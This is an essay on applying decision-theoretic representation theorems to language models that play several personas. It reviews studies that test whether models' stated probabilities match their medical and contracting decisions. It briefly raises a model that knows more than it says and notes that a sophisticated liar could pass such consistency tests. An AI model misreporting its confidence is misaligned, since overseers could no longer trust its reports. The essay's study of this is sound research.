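# Whose preferences would a representation theorem describe in a language model that simulates personas?

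## What is a representation theorem, and what does it say about an agent?

A representation theorem is a result in decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. It shows that if an agent's preferences among options satisfy certain axioms, one can describe the agent as weighing each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is and how much the agent wants it. Since Frank Ramsey's work of 1926, philosophers and economists have used such theorems to infer what people believe, and how strongly, from what they choose. The method is harder to apply to language models, because a single network writes the choices of many different characters.

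In a hypothetical example, a user asks a language model to play a cautious doctor and offers it a choice between a sure 6 units of money and a bet that pays 10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. The doctor takes the 6. The user then asks the same model to play a gambler, who takes the bet even over a sure 8. When the user asks for no role, the default assistant takes the bet over a sure 6 but prefers a sure 8 to the bet. The same network produces all three sets of choices. Decision theorists use choices like these to measure how strongly a person believes it will rain, but here it is unclear whose belief they would be measuring.

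A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program samples one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and feeds the longer sequence back in (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides the making of a chatbot into two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training then adjusts the network using example responses and human rankings of its answers. This report uses "network" to mean the trained weights and the computation they carry out, whichever character is speaking. A character is any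 person-like figure whose words and choices the network produces. The assistant persona is the default character that post-training refines and that users normally talk to. These definitions leave open whether the network or any character has preferences.

### From a bet to a number

An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks the first higher. Some authors take this ranking to be a disposition to choose, and others take it to be a comparative attitude, like wanting one thing more than another, but the mathematics is the same either way. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent favours an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the option will lead to that outcome. An agent maximises expected utility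 if it always ranks options by their expected utility.

Now run this backwards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the rain bet and a sure 7 units, and suppose its utility is linear in units, so that each extra unit is worth as much to it as the last. If it maximises expected utility, the two options must have equal sums:

credence in rain × 10 + credence in no rain × 0 = 7

So its credence in rain is 0.7. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, gives the general version, which he calls the betting formula:

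credence = (utility of the bet − utility of losing) / (utility of winning − utility of losing)

In other words, the credence is the bet's position on the agent's utility scale when the losing outcome is set at 0 and the winning one at 1. The formula assumes that the agent's credences in rain and in no rain sum to 1.

The credences we infer depend on the assumption of linear utility. Say the doctor is indifferent between the bet and a sure 5 units, and the gambler between the bet and a sure 9. With linear utility, their credences in rain are 0.5 and 0.9. But both could also have a credence of 0.7. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 10 units at 1. The doctor's indifference then fits a credence of 0.7 if 5 units have a utility of 0.7 for him, and the gambler's fits the same credence if 9 units have a utility of 0.7 for the gambler. On this second description, the two characters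 agree about the chance of rain and differ only in how they value money. A single indifference point for each character is compatible with both descriptions, so the theorems use a pattern of choices rich enough to determine utilities as well as credences.

### What the classical theorems assume and derive

Ramsey worked out the agent's utilities before its credences. He assumed that there is some proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, and in which it has a credence of exactly one half. A fair coin landing heads will usually do. To test this, we check that the agent is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes on heads and the worse on tails, and getting them the other way round. We can then use the coin to compare differences in utility. If the agent is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then the difference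 in utility between A and B equals the difference between C and D. With enough prizes, we can build a whole utility scale out of equal steps. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius. Once we have the scale, the betting formula gives the agent's credence in rain. This solves the problem of the doctor and the gambler, provided that each of them answers enough questions about coin bets.

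Bradley (2004) argues in *Ramsey's representation theorem* that Ramsey's proof depends on a novel use of Hölder's theory of measurement and should be understood as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. Bradley separates this problem from that of justifying the claim that rational belief obeys the laws of probability, and complains that decision theorists often confuse the two. Only the measurement problem matters for deciding who or what holds a credence.

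In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a utility function from an agent's ranking of lotteries whose probabilities are stated in advance, as on a roulette wheel. The ranking must be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity means that if the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, mixing a small enough chance of any other prize, however good or bad, into either lottery does not overturn that preference. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. The resulting utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not yield credences, because the probabilities are given at the start. An experimenter who writes the odds into a prompt can therefore hope to recover a model's utilities this way, but not anyone's credences about events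 such as rain.

Leonard Savage, in 1954, put in neither probabilities nor utilities. His agent ranks acts, and an act is simply a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. The rain bet is an act: 10 units in the rainy states and nothing in the dry ones. His main axioms are these:

- The ranking is complete: of any two acts, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
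- The ranking is transitive: an agent that ranks f at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, ranks f at least as high as h.
- The sure-thing principle holds: if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, their order depends only on what they bring about within that event.

Suppose one act pays 10 units if it rains and nothing if it snows, a second pays nothing if it rains and 10 if it snows, and both pay 3 if the day is dry. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent who prefers the first act must still prefer it when both acts pay 50 on a dry day. People systematically violate this seemingly harmless principle in the choices that Maurice Allais devised, where the shared payment makes the outcome of one option certain.

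Savage needed further postulates. The agent's ranking of prizes must not depend on the state in which it receives them, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The agent must prefer at least one prize to another, and events must be divisible into ever finer parts. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* breaks his proof into three steps. Savage first defines comparative confidence. An agent has at least as much confidence in rain as in snow if, whenever one prize is better than another, it likes a bet that gives the better prize if it rains and the worse prize otherwise at least as much as the same bet on snow. He then shows that exactly one probability function agrees with all these comparisons, and finally derives the utilities.

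Comparisons can yield exact probabilities by identifying events that the agent treats as equally probable. Suppose there are four states, and the agent is as willing to stake a prize on the first state as on the other three together, and equally willing to stake it on any one of those three. Then the first state must have probability 1/2, and each of the others 1/6. Savage's postulates guarantee that the possible states can always be divided into equally probable events, as finely as one likes. His theorem therefore gives a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

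Uniqueness requires strong assumptions. Elliott points out that Savage needs every function from states to outcomes to be available as an act, including bizarre ones, and needs an uncountable set of states in which no event is too small to split. Decision theorists widely regard such conditions as the least plausible part of any representation theorem, and no experiment could collect a ranking of so many acts from a person or a machine. There are separate theorems for finite sets of choices. So when a researcher reports a single credence function for an agent, the agent's choices alone will rarely have determined it.

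Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, does not separate acts, states and consequences. The agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts, by how welcome their truth would be. The central axiom is an averaging condition: if two propositions exclude each other and the agent prefers one of them, then "one or the other" ranks between the two. Jeffrey and Bolker derive both credences and desirabilities (their term for utilities), but the ranking determines credences less precisely than in Savage's theory. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain, whose desirability is +1, and 0.5 in a dry day, whose desirability is −1, with the tautology at 0. If we multiply the credence in every proposition by one plus half its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor, the credence in rain rises to 0.75 and the desirabilities become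 2/3 for rain and −2 for a dry day. The ranking of all propositions stays the same, as long as none started at a desirability of −2 or lower, so it fits a credence in rain of either 0.5 or 0.75. The ambiguity disappears only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### Constructs from choice, or causes of it

Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist and a behaviourist reading of claims like "the agent has credence 0.7". On the mentalist reading, credences are real psychological states that, together with utilities, cause behaviour. The behaviourist reading, common in microeconomics, treats a credence as a formal construct out of choices, so attributing one to an agent just summarises a pattern in what it chooses. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* draws a similar line between realists, who explain an agent's preferences by its credences, and constructivists,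 who explain the shape of the probability function by the preferences and some conventions for writing them down.

For a human, which reading one takes seldom affects whose preferences they are, because the person who makes the choices also has the states that cause them. In the rain case, the readings could attribute the preferences to different things, because the doctor chooses the sure 6, at least in the text, while whatever caused that choice is in the network.

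The mentalist also faces the problem that the theorems don't settle what causes an agent's preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which fit an agent with probabilistic beliefs also fit an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability, unless one assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through a version of his example, which replaces each credence p with 9p + 1. The agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain now has degrees of belief of 7.3 and 3.7, and its degree of belief in a certainty is 10. These are not probabilities on any scale, since the parts sum to 11 and the whole is 10. The decision rule also changes, so that the agent now multiplies its degree of belief in each outcome by the outcome's utility, subtracts the utility once,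 and adds up the results. With linear utility, the rain bet scores 7.3 × 10 − 10 = 63, and the dry branch adds nothing. The sure 7 units score 10 × 7 − 7 = 63, so the agent is indifferent, as before. Every score is nine times the old expected utility, so the two agents always make the same choices.

Another example in the same paper is harder to dismiss as a change of units, like Fahrenheit for Celsius. In it, the agent gives rain an ordinary probability of 0.5, and a unit of money is worth 1.4 to it on a rainy day and 0.6 on a dry one. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 × 1.4 = 7. The sure 7 units are worth 0.5 × 7 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 7 × 0.6, which is also 7. This agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but it makes the same choices as an agent that thinks rain is more than twice as likely as dry weather. Savage's uniqueness result holds only among descriptions in which a prize is worth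 the same in every state, and we can't tell from the agent's choices whether that is true of it.

A constructivist can accept all of these descriptions as ways of writing down the same preferences. On the realism that the paper favours, Zynda's stretched scale is only a different notation, but the agent for whom the value of money shifts has a different psychology. That seems right, since it would be odd to say that an agent who thinks rain has an even chance and one who thinks it likely believe the same thing about rain. But the realist then needs evidence other than an agent's choices to tell which psychology it has.

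In *Rejecting Representationalism*, an earlier version of their 2011 article, Meacham and Weisberg conclude from gaps like this one that the theorems cannot show what credences are. They remark that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, keeps all his preferences but swaps his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem still assigns him the credences he had before the swap.

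Closing the gap requires a further premise linking the numbers in the theorem to the agent's actual credences, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that no version of this premise works. As an empirical claim about people in general, it conflicts with evidence that people violate the sure-thing principle and that their preferences reverse in ways that break transitivity. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If one claims only an approximate fit, other theories such as cumulative prospect theory fit better. If one restricts the claim to agents who would satisfy the axioms perfectly, there is no evidence either way, because nobody has met such an agent. The last option is to define "credence" as whatever the theorem assigns. The premise is then true by definition, but it is no longer about credences in the ordinary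 sense. The definition also makes the advice to maximise expected utility empty, because anyone with credences in the defined sense already follows it.

Much of the empirical half of this argument concerns human psychology and does not carry over to machines. A language model might satisfy the axioms better than people do, or much worse. The bank machine example still applies, because the step from "it can be represented this way" to "it is this way" needs support for any system. The need is more pressing for an artefact that produces human-sounding choices.

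The best reply comes from Elliott, who defends accounts that give preferences a special role in what credences are. Eriksson and Hájek had imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent among all things, so that no bet could reveal what he believes. Elliott agrees that this example refutes the view that credences are nothing more than an agent's present preferences, but he doubts that the classical authors held it. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, and both he and Savage allowed that people who violate their axioms still have partial beliefs. Elliott himself thinks a credence is an inner state that plays a certain causal role. That role includes responding to evidence and much else, but its largest part is the state's effect on preferences, including those the agent would have if it wanted different things.

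He illustrates this with a transparent robot, Robo, which has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Different settings of the two can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone does not reveal the settings. An investigator who understands Robo's insides can hold the belief compartment fixed, try every setting of the desire compartment and map the preferences that result. Two belief states that produce the same preferences under one set of desires will produce different preferences under another. Suppose one monk has a credence of 0.7 in rain and another has a credence of 0.5. They choose alike because neither prefers anything. If both had a linear taste for money and could choose between the rain bet and a sure 6 units, the first would take the bet and the second would take the 6 units.

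Elliott also responds to the objection that people don't conform to expected utility theory. He replies that nearly all rival theories keep something close to the betting formula and add a correction, such as one for attitudes to risk, so credence and preference are still connected even if expected utility theory isn't exactly right. He expects human brains to fit any such theory only roughly, and he wants to interpret an inner state by what it does in a typical, well-functioning member of the kind.

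This seems to rescue the idea that choice has a special bearing on credence. It also requires more evidence than a list of actual choices, because one has to know what the agent would choose if its desires changed but its beliefs did not. With people this is mostly a thought experiment, but something like it looks feasible with a language model, because a researcher can rerun the same conversation with one sentence altered. If the altered sentence turns the doctor into the gambler, however, the researcher may have changed Robo's desires and left his beliefs alone, or she may have replaced Robo with a different robot. Elliott's procedure cannot determine which happened, because it takes the robot as given.

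### One ranking, one owner

Each of the classical theorems starts from a single preference ranking, and nothing in the axioms identifies whose ranking it is. Savage's ranking, for example, is a relation between acts, with no label to mark one comparison as the doctor's and the next as the gambler's. The analyst has to decide which choices go into the ranking before any theorem applies. For a human subject, this decision is usually so easy that nobody notices making it, because the choices all belong to the person being studied.

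In the rain case, the whole difficulty is deciding which choices belong to the same agent. The doctor ranks a sure 6 units above the bet, and the gambler ranks the bet above a sure 8. Both presumably rank 8 units above 6. If we combine these choices into one ranking, the bet ranks above 8, 8 above 6, and 6 above the bet. This violates transitivity, so no expected utility description fits the combined ranking. If we separate the choices by character, the cycle disappears, and each ranking may have its own credences and utilities. The axioms can show that the combined ranking is incoherent, but not whether it came from one incoherent agent or several coherent ones.

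## Can a language model's choices reveal credences at all?

Suppose we study only the doctor, not the gambler. His choices may form a perfectly good ranking, but a decision theorist could still struggle to infer a credence in rain from them. The prizes are imaginary, the answers can vary from one run to the next, and the inferred credence depends on what we assume the doctor values.

### Bets without a payout

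Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that decision theory's standard methods for measuring beliefs will work on language models. One method is to let a person choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Another is to pay for forecasts. If the person announces a credence of x, the experimenter pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. A person maximises their expected payment by announcing their actual credence. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7, for example, can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7 and 75 cents for announcing 0.9. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money or has preferences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein add that models' behaviour is limited, because they output probabilities over tokens,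 do no long-term planning and have no robust way to change the world.

They propose looking for beliefs inside the network instead, because researchers have far better access to it than to a human brain. A researcher can read every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes while producing its output), alter some of them and see how the output changes. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes in activations and predicts whether the sentence being processed is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal pattern belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the network ought to get right, coherent across negations, conjunctions and paraphrases, uniform across subjects, and used by the network to produce its output.

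Existing probes do badly on some of these conditions. Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified over 80% of a collection of common facts correctly, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The condition about use is hard to check for a different reason. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so we can't predict what a network will do with a belief unless we know its goals. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also predict truth better than chance by detecting desires, if the strength of the desires happened to correlate with truth. So even a researcher who looks inside the network has to separate belief from desire, which is also the hardest part of inferring credences from choices.

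The premises about planning and action described the models of 2024 and no longer hold. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models repaired faults in software repositories using up to 70 tool calls per task, and models can now complete much longer tasks. The amount of choice data was probably never the real constraint. A researcher can put the same question to the same network thousands of times without earlier answers carrying over. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves list this resetting among the advantages of studying models.

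The doubts about preferences and payment remain. An operator could give a model a real account to spend from, but this would show only that it can receive money, not that it wants any. Savage's theorem doesn't require anyone to be paid, since most of the acts it requires an agent to rank could never be carried out. But a real payout gives us a reason to think that a person's choices express their preferences. Without one, the words "I'll take the 6 units" may just be a likely continuation of the prompt. In the rain case, the units exist only in the story, where the doctor receives them. His choice can still be evidence of his preferences, much as a line in a novel can be evidence of a character's, but it is much weaker evidence that the network wants anything.

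### What researchers measure instead

Researchers already ascribe credences to models without using bets. Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean this literally, claiming that models have the same kind of mental states as people. For example, some researchers worry that a model could state well-calibrated probabilities merely by imitating a well-calibrated person (someone who is right about 80% of the things they call 80% likely). This worry makes sense only if having credences is different from producing good probabilities.

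Researchers measure a language model's credences in three ways. They ask the model to state its credence as a number, ask it a question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability that the network assigns to a token such as "True". If 95 runs out of 100 name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the counting method gives the model a credence of about 0.95 that he directed it.

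The user's settings can change these results. Before sampling, the program divides the network's raw score for each token by a number called the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" has 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" rises to 0.84, and at 2 it falls to 0.60. Another setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, every sampled answer is "Yes". The network's weights are the same throughout, so these figures can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and keeping all the tokens. They say that even then we have no positive account of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

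Token probabilities also belong to words, whereas credences belong to propositions. "Yes", "yes" and "sure" all affirm that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, so we might add up their probabilities. We might also discard the probability on irrelevant words like "triangle" and rescale the rest. But the network may put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine these into one credence. The probabilities also sometimes change when the researcher asks "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

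Choices would help with some of these problems. Suppose a researcher offers the model a choice between the rain bet and a sure sum, and raises the sum until the model takes each option half the time. Changing the temperature enlarges or shrinks the difference between the two answers' scores, but equal scores give equal probabilities at any temperature, so the switching point doesn't move, at least if the answer is a single token and the model writes no reasoning first. The terms of the bet also specify which proposition the credence is about, and the betting formula turns the switching point into a number without a rule for interpreting "probably".

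Inferring credences from choices doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, since the sure sum at which the model switches between that sum and the bet may change when the researcher rephrases the bet or mentions the sum first. It doesn't rule out imitation either, because a network can produce a well-calibrated person's bets as easily as that person's forecasts. It also would not show that the model has mental states. Keeling and Street point out that consistent choices are the right evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense, but that such credences give no insight into the processing behind the choices.

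### One choice, many credences

Any chooser, human or not, might also be like the agent who valued money more on rainy days. Economists call such utility state-dependent. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between receiving 3 units if it rains and receiving 7 units if it doesn't. His indifference fits a credence in rain of 0.7 if he values a unit equally in either weather, or 0.5 if he values it 7/3 times as much when it rains. Both options are worth 2.1 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Any other credence strictly between 0 and 1 also fits if the relative value of a rainy-day unit is adjusted. For example, a credence of 0.9 fits if a rainy-day unit is worth 7/27 as much as a dry-day unit.

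More bets on the weather won't narrow this down. A bet that pays *a* units if it rains and *b* units if it doesn't is worth

*a* × (credence in rain × value of a rainy-day unit) + *b* × (credence in no rain × value of a dry-day unit)

The doctor's choices determine only the ratio of the two products in brackets, here 7 to 3, so they can't separate a credence from the value next to it. Ramsey's coin can't separate them either. Adding coin tosses to the bets would show how much better 10 units are than 5 on a rainy day, and likewise on a dry day, but any choice that trades rainy-day units against dry-day units also involves the chance of rain. To get a single answer, we have to assume, as Savage did, that a prize is worth the same in every state.

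With small sums of money and ordinary weather, this assumption seems harmless. It looks much worse when the agent has reason to care about the state itself. Imagine that the doctor has to decide whether to diagnose a patient as ill. He should do so if

credence in illness × cost of missing the illness > credence in no illness × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a doctor is undecided about whether to diagnose a patient as ill. His credence in illness is 0.5 if he considers the two possible mistakes equally bad, but 0.3 if he considers missing an illness 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm. To find out which, we need evidence other than the diagnosis about either his credence or how bad he considers each mistake. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the probability it states when asked.

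### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities. They used GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases came from records of structural heart disease and diabetes, and from a paediatric expert's statistical models of childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers sampled 200 cases from each of these four domains and ran each case five times. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation with the same facts, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred (declined to decide).

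The tests assume very little about the model's preferences. They allow for a chooser that acts partly at random, as long as it tends to choose options with higher expected utility. Utility may depend on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the symptoms. Without this restriction, one could explain any set of diagnoses by assigning the model a high utility for diagnosing people with those symptoms, whatever its credence that they are ill.

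The sufficiency test checks whether the decision carries information about illness that the stated probability lacks. Say a model gives a probability of 0.3 for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses forty of them as ill. If those forty turn out to be ill more often than the other sixty, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and domain failed this test. To see how much was left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted illness from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were too uncertain to exclude zero. By domain, the reduction ranged from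 2.1% for fever to 16.3% for heart disease.

The monotonicity test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. It is needed because a model that stated random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues sorted the cases into five bands by stated probability and looked for some assignment of utilities on which the decisions moved, from each band to the next, towards options that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama's decisions on fever, violated even the weaker version.

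Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's data satisfy both conditions exactly when a chooser of the kind they describe, who really held the stated probabilities, could have produced the same data. They say that passing is closer to failing to falsify the model's report than to proving it, and a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also pass.

A model that is systematically wrong about its own credences could also satisfy both conditions, because they depend on the order of the stated probabilities and not on their size. Suppose a model acts on a credence of 0.5 whenever it states 0.3, and understates the odds of illness by the same factor for every patient. If it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, it will choose between the two diagnoses exactly like a model whose credences match its stated probabilities and which gives a missed illness 7/3 times as much weight as a false alarm.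 The tests can show that a stated probability is a poor guide to decisions, but they don't solve the identification problem.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of the patients who fit a description are over 50, and a model states a probability of 0.4 for the patients over 50 and 0.2 for the rest, it should state 0.3 when it doesn't know the age. The models typically missed these averages by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the real data did, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So a model's stated probabilities can apparently be a fair guide to its decisions even if they don't obey the laws of probability.

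In a follow-up with the same models and domains, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the stated probabilities to infer what the models value. They treated each stated probability as the model's credence and estimated the relative losses for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They also asked each model what losses it would assign, and ran a version in which they added the model's stated probability to the decision prompt. The figures below are the percentages of decisions that matched the one with the lowest expected loss.

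| Model | Costs stated by the model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted after adding its stated probability to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The models described their own costs badly. But the comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they came from the same decisions they were then used to explain. Several models also deferred almost every time in some settings, and a low cost of deferral will match that behaviour almost regardless of the model's credences. So a match of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the decisions came from weighing probabilities against costs.

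In the last column, GPT-5 with high reasoning went from matching three-quarters of the time to matching every time once the prompt repeated its stated probability. Repeating that number should have made little difference if the model had already been acting on it. Its fitted costs also changed, since all the models tended to defer less once the prompt contained a probability.

Yamin and colleagues found the same side effect when they supplied the true probability of illness. They predicted how much this would improve the model's decisions if it changed its credence and kept its costs. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, which rose to 0.75 when they also let the costs change. Telling a model which costs to use had a smaller side effect. Predictions that assumed the model would adopt those costs and keep its credences had a correlation of 0.56 with the results,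 which rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs the model seemed to have adopted. The two higher correlations are inflated because the costs were estimated from the same decisions whose effects they were used to predict. Even so, telling a model which costs to use looks like a rough way to carry out Elliott's proposal to vary an agent's desires while holding its beliefs fixed, which supplying probabilities doesn't seem to do because it appears to change both.

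When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10%, the typical fitted cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Random misreporting is therefore an unlikely source of error, but the test doesn't cover a model that always states 0.3 and acts on 0.5.

### Contracts for code

Barkan and colleagues used simulated work contracts to test the link between stated probabilities and decisions. They told models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families that they were software contractors who would earn $1 for each correct Python program and pay $1 for each incorrect one. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts. On average, the models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would yield no profit. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and received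 the result before the next offer.

All the models were overconfident, and remained so after repeated failures. But their decisions fitted their stated likelihoods well. Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much profit it had made so far, and looked in each group for a threshold of stated likelihood above which the model accepted and below which it declined. The best thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions.

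They then calculated utilities from the thresholds, at which a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 when the model has made no profit, and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1 at 1. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (utility of −$1) = 0, so the utility of losing a dollar is −4, and the loss counts four times as much as the gain. Continuing in this way for each level of profit, Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse. They also report, as a sign of rationality, that every model's utility increased with profit, but their formula guarantees this. It makes each step up in utility equal to the previous step multiplied by (1 − threshold) / threshold, which is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. The evidence for rationality is therefore how well the thresholds predicted the decisions.

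Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. The prompt asked for the likelihood and then the decision in a single reply, so the network computed the decision with the stated likelihood already in its context. The medical results show how much that can matter. The prompt also told the model to decline any contract on which it wasn't confident, so its apparent risk aversion may just be the result of following that instruction. The dollars, like the units in the rain case, existed only in the text.

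Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour brings back the identification problem. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, although its average stated likelihood had fallen comparatively little. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of high risk aversion, but the credence behind its decisions may instead have fallen further than its stated likelihoods. They acknowledge that a model's self-reports may not match a "true confidence" that guides its decisions, and offer the thresholds as evidence that they do. But the thresholds fit both explanations, since a model that accepts only when it states at least 0.9 could be very averse to losses or could have a credence of only 0.5 when it states 0.9.

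### The speaker and the chooser

All three studies assume that the stated credence and the preferences behind the decision have the same bearer, meaning that they belong to the same entity. If a human doctor states a probability of 0.3 but treats her patient as though it were 0.5, she is misreporting her credence or has unusual priorities.

A language model might answer the question about probability as an epidemiologist would, and the question about diagnosis as a cautious family doctor would. Each character could be consistent, and the mismatch would come from comparing one character's credence with the other's decision. Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure of the sufficiency test as a sign that an agent knows more than it says, but the failure could equally come from two agents that know different things. A good match wouldn't show that there is only one agent, since two characters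 written by the same network can draw on the same medical knowledge and would often agree. Asking for both answers in a single reply, as Barkan and colleagues did, makes a change of character less likely but lets the stated number influence the decision. Asking in separate conversations removes that influence, but also the best reason to think that the speaker and the chooser are the same.

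## Why does it matter whose choices are put together?

Suppose a network writes three characters who each rank the same three options. The first ranks them abc, from best to worst, the second bca and the third cab. All three rankings are transitive. A researcher who doesn't know about the characters asks about each pair many times, and each character answers a third of the time. Two thirds of the answers favour a over b, because the first and third characters prefer a. Two thirds also favour b over c, and two thirds favour c over a. If she treats the more common answer for each pair as the preference of a single agent, that agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and no utility function fits those preferences.

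This is the paradox Condorcet found in majority voting. Here it comes entirely from pooling, which means treating choices made under different prompts or characters as one agent's choices. Pooling the doctor's and the gambler's choices also produced a cycle, but the prompt states their roles, so we could separate the choices again. In this case the prompt states no role, and the researcher can't tell from the record which character gave which answer.

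### Mixtures of rankings

She could stop looking for a single ranking. In a random utility model, the utility of each option varies at random from one choice to the next, and the probability of choosing a over b is the probability that a has the higher utility at that moment. As *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) recounts, Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that such a model is equivalent to a mixture of rankings, in which the chooser draws one ranking on each occasion, with fixed probabilities, and follows it. The model describes a population of characters with fixed rankings just as well as it describes one character whose ranking changes, so we can't infer from a good fit how many choosers there are.

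With three options and no ties, the choices fit some mixture of rankings exactly when

1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

The sum stays in this range because every ranking satisfies either one or two of the three comparisons. Satisfying all three would require a cycle, and satisfying none would require a cycle in the other direction. The sum is the average number satisfied across the mixture, so it lies between 1 and 2 for any mixture of rankings.

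The three characters give 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, which is the upper limit. The rankings abc, bca and cab each agree with two of the comparisons, and the other three possible rankings agree with only one. So if the answers come from a mixture of rankings, a sum of 2 means that the mixture contains only abc, bca and cab, and the individual rates then fix the share of each at one third. Data are rarely this informative. If the answers split evenly on every pair, the sum is 1.5, and the answers could come from equal numbers of abc and cba characters, from equal numbers of all six rankings, or from a chooser who tosses a coin each time.

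*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) explains that checking every set of three in this way is enough for up to five options. With more options, further conditions are needed, and their number grows very quickly. For eight options, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) cites a lower limit of 488,602,996 conditions in the complete list. In practice, a computer can instead search directly for a mixture that fits, since seven options have only 5,040 possible rankings.

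Now suppose that the answers favour a over b, b over c and c over a nine times out of ten each, so that the sum is 2.7. No population of characters with transitive rankings, in any proportions, could have produced these answers if the same mixture answered all three questions. A language model may not meet that condition, because it seems quite likely that a question about medicine brings out a different character from a question about gambling. If the question about a and b brought out the abc character, the question about b and c the bca character, and the question about c and a the cab character, the sum would be 3, even though every character is transitive.

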